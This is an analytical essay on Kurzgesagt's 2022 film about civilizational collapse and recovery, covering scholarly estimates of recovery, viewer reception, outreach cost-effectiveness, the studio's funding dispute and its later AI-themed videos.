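Haydn Belfield discusses the same problem in "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", which follows a chapter by Kemp in a 2023 volume described in P2P Foundation's *How Worlds Collapse*. He thinks a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or be unrecoverable, but says neither can be ruled out. His view is close to the film's "seems likely", and the evidence probably doesn't support more confidence than that. Rodriguez's 97 percent is better read as the result of her assumptions than as a measured probability.

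### Coal

Early industry used coal to produce the enormous heat needed to make steel, brick and cement. One explanation of why Britain industrialized first is that wages there were high and coal made energy cheap, so replacing workers with machines saved money. After a collapse, labour would be scarce again, but without easily accessible coal, energy would be expensive too.

Survivors would need coal near the surface, which they could dig with simple tools. A country can have large coal reserves with little of it near the surface. Kemp notes that fossil fuels now yield less energy for each unit of energy used to extract them, because people have already exhausted the richest and most accessible deposits.

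Charcoal is the obvious substitute. It burns hotter than coal and people can make it as long as they have forests, but industry moved to coal because timber was harder to get. Wind and water could drive generators. Researchers fitted a generator to a traditional windmill and produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. An average European uses about 40,000, counting all forms of energy, so one such windmill would support roughly one person at today's standard of living. Early industry would need much less per head, though, and water turbines do better. Survivors could also melt down scrap from abandoned cities before they had to smelt ore.

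Rodriguez isn't sure whether all this would make the second attempt slower or faster, which is why the first factor in her table runs from 0.5 to 1.5. She guesses that leftover materials would more than make up for the missing fuel, but she is less confident that they would if civilization collapsed many times.

MacAskill is more worried about fuel. By his estimates, keeping the easily accessible fossil fuels in the ground would cut the risk of an unrecovered collapse this century by more than 1 in 2,000. That is a tiny effect by the standards of ordinary policy, but a longtermist would give it great weight because most of humanity's future is at stake.

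Clover also objected to the coal argument on moral grounds, arguing that MacAskill treats a collapse as a problem of re-industrialization and so brushes aside the deaths of billions of people to emphasize the benefit of future population growth. A longtermist can answer that those deaths are terrible in themselves, even when future people are counted too, and that losing the future would be a further harm. MacAskill also wants to stop burning coal because of the climate, so in this case both concerns support the same policy.

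That answer works for coal, where nobody has to choose between preventing a disaster and helping a distant society rebuild after one. It works less well when the two compete for a fixed budget. Longtermist arithmetic could then favour rebuilding, even if that saved nobody alive today.

### Climate and linked risks

The philosopher Eric Schliesser criticizes how MacAskill's chapter on collapse treats climate change. MacAskill calls it a "colossal injustice" that extreme warming would do the most harm to the poor countries that did least to cause it. Schliesser writes in Crooked Timber that MacAskill confronts injustice nowhere else in the book, and that he moves straight on to whether civilization would collapse. Schliesser thinks this follows from MacAskill's approach, because a theory that looks only forward and counts enormous numbers of future people gives little reason to discuss reparations.

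Schliesser's other objection is to MacAskill's probabilities. MacAskill says that efforts to decarbonize could stall because international cooperation breaks down or because technology stagnates, and gives each about a one in three chance. Schliesser says MacAskill treats these as independent when they are almost certainly linked. A world war, for example, would end cooperation and make most other risks worse. MacAskill himself says that war between great powers raises other risks, but Schliesser doesn't see this reflected in MacAskill's numbers.

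The chance of both risks occurring is one in nine if they are independent and one in three if they always occur together. Links between them can therefore make it up to three times as likely that both occur. But links also lower the chance that at least one occurs, from five in nine to as little as one in three, so Schliesser hasn't shown that every estimate in the book is too low. Still, a global collapse probably requires several things to fail together, so ignoring the links would distort that estimate most.

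Climate change is also more dangerous to a recovery than to the society that causes it. MacAskill expects rich countries to adapt even to seven to ten degrees of warming, but survivors of a nuclear war or a pandemic would no longer live in rich countries. They would have to farm in the same heat without air conditioning, new seed varieties or imported food. Rodriguez gives a similar reason for becoming more pessimistic. Temperatures might not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years, and farming could be much harder throughout that time than it was for the first farmers.

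### What kind of society would recover

An industrial dictatorship with slaves would count as a recovery in the film's sense. Belfield thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, because they could be much worse for later progress than today's.

Kemp's history gives some support to this worry. An analysis of 3,539 skeletons from the Near East found two main waves of violence before 400 BC, one when the first states formed and the other when the Bronze Age empires fell and new states replaced them. Kemp concludes that most of the violence in a collapse comes from small groups of armed men trying to build the next empire. If he is right, the people best placed to organize a recovery might be among the least suited to run it.

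Rodriguez is more hopeful about institutions. She points out that they often outlast technology, since many modern norms go back to old religions and Western political institutions still resemble Roman ones. But slavery and absolute monarchy also lasted for thousands of years. Her estimate depends on the survival of institutions that help growth, which don't always make a society free or decent.

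MacAskill has since put more weight on the quality of the future. In the *Better Futures* essays, which Forethought published in 2025, he argues that avoiding catastrophe isn't enough, because a civilization that survives could still fall far short of its potential.

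## How the video was received, 2022 to 2026

### Release day

The video had 1.2 million views in less than a day. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, pointed out that this was more than a hundred times the number of active effective altruists in 2019. The top comments under the video were mostly critical, and the same commenter listed their complaints. One person's summary of the first few hours isn't enough to establish how common each complaint was, but readers can check most of the complaints against the script.

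Many highly upvoted comments asked for a different title because the film doesn't answer the question in its title. Forum members then noticed that the title had changed to "Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse? And Could We Recover?" This described the content better but still implied that the film answered the first question. Soon afterwards another member saw only the original title, and VoiceTube listed the film under it on 21 August. Kurzgesagt seems to have reversed the change within days, though it is unclear why. The studio made much larger changes in 2024, when viewers criticized a video on exercise as too simplified. It consulted more experts and released a new version two months later.

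Some viewers complained that the narrator never mentions asteroids, supervolcanoes or the Bronze Age collapse. The first two omissions matter little, because the narrator doesn't specify what kills 99 percent of people in the video's hypothetical catastrophe. Leaving out the Bronze Age collapse is more serious. The narrator worries that modern civilization is fragile because its parts depend on each other. After 1200 BC, several connected states in the eastern Mediterranean failed within decades, so their collapse would have tested that worry better than the video's example of Rome does.

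Viewers also called the film too optimistic. They said its ways of rebuilding were scientifically possible but implausible, because the narrator never explains how survivors would overcome social and political obstacles. The script supports this criticism, since it covers food, factories, coal and libraries, but not who would govern 80 million survivors or what would stop them fighting over farmland. This is probably the most important complaint, and it is similar to Kemp's and Belfield's worries about who would run a recovered world.

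The criticism that the video is Eurocentric is partly right. Rome and medieval Europe take up most of the history, and the narrator judges the long-run damage of the Black Death by Europe's economy and technology. But the narrator also names Aksum and Teotihuacan, and one of the two main examples of recovery is Hiroshima, so some viewers were wrong to say that the video mentions no other cultures or empires.

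Other viewers objected to the comparisons with ancient societies, arguing that modern technology makes people safer from dangers such as pandemics. The narrator does rely on old cases, but argues that technology also creates new dangers, including engineered viruses. Both claims could be true, since modern medicine might contain a natural outbreak but fail against a virus designed to be both contagious and deadly.

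Two complaints fit the video poorly. Some viewers thought that it and "The Last Human" distracted from suffering today by putting too much weight on hypothetical future people. That criticism fits "The Last Human" much better, since "Is Civilization on the Brink of Collapse?" spends only a few sentences on future generations. Others doubted that AI could threaten humanity, because they thought artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can) was very hard to build and a long way off. That forecast has held up poorly, and the objection was odd because the video mentions AI only once, in the book promotion.

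Finally, some viewers saw the film as sponsored publicity for MacAskill's book. It was sponsored, it came out on the book's publication day, and it ends with about 200 words recommending the book. Kurzgesagt named him as the sponsor in the video's description but not in the narration, so viewers who didn't open the description could easily have taken the film for an unpaid collaboration with an academic.

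### What effective altruists thought

The forum member who posted the video liked it more than "The Last Human" because it dealt with concrete risks and their consequences. Their reservations were that it was more about catastrophes in general than existential ones, that it seemed to treat nuclear war and climate change as threats on a level with engineered pandemics, and that it left AI to the end. The second criticism is fair for nuclear war, which the narrator names alongside pandemics in the conclusion without ranking them, but not for climate change, which the narrator mentions only in passing.

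The same member was also unsure about the tone. They took the film's main message to be that there might be risks to global society, "but we'll definitely make it back". In the script, recovery only "seems likely", but a viewer could easily come away with the stronger message after several minutes of reasons for optimism. The member wondered whether a reassuring film that wins broad support is worth more than a gloomier one that gets a few more people to work on the risks. Longtermists do face this trade-off, and the better choice depends on whether they need public goodwill or people to do the work more.

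Another member watched the film with a couple of friends who had never heard of longtermism. The friends took away that civilizations have collapsed before, that people would probably recover if it happened again, and that we should stop burning coal to make sure of it, which they already wanted to do because of the climate. They were mostly confused about what longtermism was and how it related to effective altruism, and the film did little to start a discussion. MacAskill's guest essay in *The New York Times* cleared up the confusion and made them keener to read the book. This anecdote involves very few people, but their confusion is unsurprising because the narrator never uses the word "longtermism".

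Effective altruists had liked "The Last Human" much more. One called it a longtermist motivational video. Another was moved by how many of the top comments came from inspired viewers, though a smaller share of the newest comments were as positive. Even then, one objected that the narrator mentioned asteroids, climate change, nuclear weapons and disease but not AI.

### What such films achieve

The best figures on what viewers did next also come from "The Last Human", whose description linked to an article on longtermism by 80,000 Hours. When the video had 4.2 million views, 3,134 people had clicked through to the article, or about 0.07 percent of views. Of those, 85 subscribed to the 80,000 Hours newsletter, which works out at one new subscriber for every 49,000 views. The organisation put the sign-up rate at 2.24 percent, against an average of 4.2 percent across its site. (Dividing 85 by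 3,134 gives 2.7 percent, so it must have counted visitors in a slightly different way.)

Click counts leave out anyone who searched for the subject a month later, bought the book, or recognized the idea when a friend brought it up, but they do suggest that very few viewers act on a film straight away. Comments under Kurzgesagt's film on factory farming offer similar evidence. In *Kurzgesagt video on factory farming*, a thread on the same forum, an effective altruist reported reading the first couple of pages of comments and finding many complaints about greedy corporations, but nobody proposing to change their own or anyone else's behaviour.

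Another approach is to ask how much attention a given sum of money buys. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried this for YouTube channels about the dangers of AI. (GiveWell is a charity evaluator known for comparing charities by cost-effectiveness.) They estimated each channel's output as

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

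and divided it by the channel's costs, including the value of unpaid work. Where creators didn't supply their own data, they assumed that people watch a third of a video on average. Qa is how influential the audience is, with 1 for a random member of the public. Qf is how well a video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI safety. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the message matches what the funder wants people to hear.

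Good channels came out at 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and paying YouTube to promote a video about 8. Those two figures are not adjusted for quality, so the comparison overstates the channels' advantage. Miles's videos had about 31.6 million viewer-minutes for an estimated $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar before any weighting. Most of his lead over advertising therefore comes from the weights, particularly the weight of 12 for the quality of his audience.

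The weights are judgments, and the data were rough. One creator replied that the post got his viewing time wrong by a factor of ten and counted $24,000 in costs when he had done only $8,000 worth of work under his grant. His numbers raised the estimate for his short videos from 18 adjusted minutes per dollar to 389. Abramovitch accepted data corrections in general but stood by the $24,000 figure because it included weeks the creator had worked unpaid.

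The same calculation for "The Last Human" gives a rough comparison for Kurzgesagt. The film is twelve and a half minutes long and had about 13.6 million views by early 2025, so if people watched a third of it on average, they spent about 56 million minutes on it. Its cost isn't public. If it cost $500,000, about four times what 80,000 Hours spent on a well-produced video for its channel AI in Context, it would still have received 112 raw minutes per dollar. That is more than three times Miles's figure, because Kurzgesagt already had a huge audience.

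A channel can attract attention cheaply without having much influence, though. Three people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos. If a funder wants new researchers, a small channel that leads a few people into the field could be a better use of money than a film that millions of people enjoy and forget. Kurzgesagt looks much better for a funder who wants the public to have heard of a problem by the time politicians debate it, but clicks and minutes watched can't measure that awareness.

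### The funding dispute

In a December 2022 video, the YouTuber The Hated One accused Kurzgesagt of having been "basically bought off by billionaires". The Hated One put the channel's income from billionaires' funds at $7 million, twice the estimated $3.5 million that supporters had given through the membership site Patreon since the channel began. Many of the sources listed with The Hated One's video concern Bill Gates's foundation, the measurement of global poverty, and carbon capture, which are closer to Gates's interests than to MacAskill's.

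Kurzgesagt answered in a statement on Reddit on 23 January 2023. Kurzgesagt said that 65 percent of its income from 2020 to 2022 came from viewers, through its shop, Patreon and YouTube advertising, and 24 percent from sponsorships and grants. It also said that it did all its research in-house and that every deal it had signed ruled out editorial influence. The Hated One published a reply.

Two months later Kurzgesagt released a video about its finances. Kurzgesagt said that over the previous eight years, 40 percent of its income had come from its shop, 13 percent from YouTube advertising and 9 percent from Patreon. About 3 percent had come from Gates organizations, 5 percent from Open Philanthropy, and 2 percent from other institutions such as the Red Cross and the UN.

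The $7 million estimate is plausible. The 2015 Gates grant and Open Philanthropy's first two contracts add up to $6.2 million to $6.4 million, although Kurzgesagt may not have received all of that money by the end of 2022. The true total could also be higher. If Open Philanthropy had paid €3 million by then and that was 5 percent of eight years' income, the 3 percent from Gates organizations would be €1.8 million, about three times the 2015 grant.

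The comparison with Patreon is misleading, however, because Patreon is a small part of what viewers pay. By the studio's figures, the shop alone brought in five times as much as Gates and Open Philanthropy together. The studio is also a little generous to itself, counting advertisers' payments as income from viewers and averaging over eight years. All of Open Philanthropy's money came after December 2021, so the average makes it look less important than it was in 2022.

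So the studio could probably have survived without these funders, but they certainly affected its choice of subjects. Open Philanthropy paid for videos on effective altruism and the long-run future. Kurzgesagt says that sponsors may suggest topic areas, such as global health or climate change, but can't influence details or conclusions. Outsiders have to take the studio's word on that limit because the contracts aren't public.

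A funder also doesn't need to dictate conclusions if it can find a studio that already agrees with it. Kurzgesagt tells potential sponsors that it loves "to work with like-minded people". Mell-Taylor complained of the channel's "neoliberal bias" in December 2021, the month of Open Philanthropy's first grant, so the films he was describing were made before that money could have affected them. This suggests that Open Philanthropy backed an outlook the studio already had. It doesn't rule out influence by the Gates Foundation, which had been funding the studio since 2015.

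The collapse video fits awkwardly with Kurzgesagt's promise that sponsors have no editorial influence. Its sponsor also collaborated on it, and it presents the argument of his book. Kurzgesagt may well have had the final say over every line, as it says it always does, but a sponsor who helps make a video has influenced it in the ordinary sense of the word.

### Later films on AI

Two years later, on 6 August 2024, Kurzgesagt released *A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?*, a film of nearly 17 minutes devoted entirely to AI. In VoiceTube's transcript, the narrator opens by saying that humans rule the Earth without competition but are about to create something that may change that. The narrator calls artificial superintelligence "our last invention" and the most powerful tool, weapon or perhaps even entity. The studio's shop offered a "Survival Kit for the Future" for viewers scared of an AI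 takeover.

In the video's description, Kurzgesagt names the learning company Brilliant as the sponsor and doesn't mention Open Philanthropy. Within two days, someone had written a note about this using X's system for adding context to posts. The note, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), called Open Philanthropy "a controversial AI policy influencer" that sponsored both Kurzgesagt and some of the film's sources. It added that Kurzgesagt disclosed this only on a separate sources page, where it denied any influence on the content.

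Naming only Brilliant as the video's sponsor was accurate if Brilliant paid for it. But Open Philanthropy had signed its third contract with the studio only fifteen months earlier, and a viewer might reasonably want to know that. The disclosure was on a linked page. If viewers opened that page as rarely as they clicked through from "The Last Human", about seven in ten thousand saw it. The studio could easily have disclosed the funding in one sentence in the video's description.

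By 2025 the studio was treating AI as a threat to its own work. On 7 October it released *AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel*, about the flood of low-quality media made with generative AI. The narrator complains that AI companies trained their models on creators' work without credit or payment, and warns that generative AI could "break the internet irreversibly" by making it harder to tell what is true. By contrast, the narrator says, two or three people check each of the studio's scripts in depth. Kurzgesagt promised that its videos would always be human-made.

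Ten months later, YouTube mistakenly penalized Kurzgesagt for AI slop. The studio had to remove a video about microscopic predators, as Kotzer (2026) reported in *YouTube Mistakenly Penalizes Popular Science Channel Kurzgesagt For AI-Generated Slop*. In December 2026, *AI and the Necessary Pain of Creation* (Kottke.org, 2026) reported that people were using increasingly powerful AI tools to upload look-alikes of Kurzgesagt's videos.
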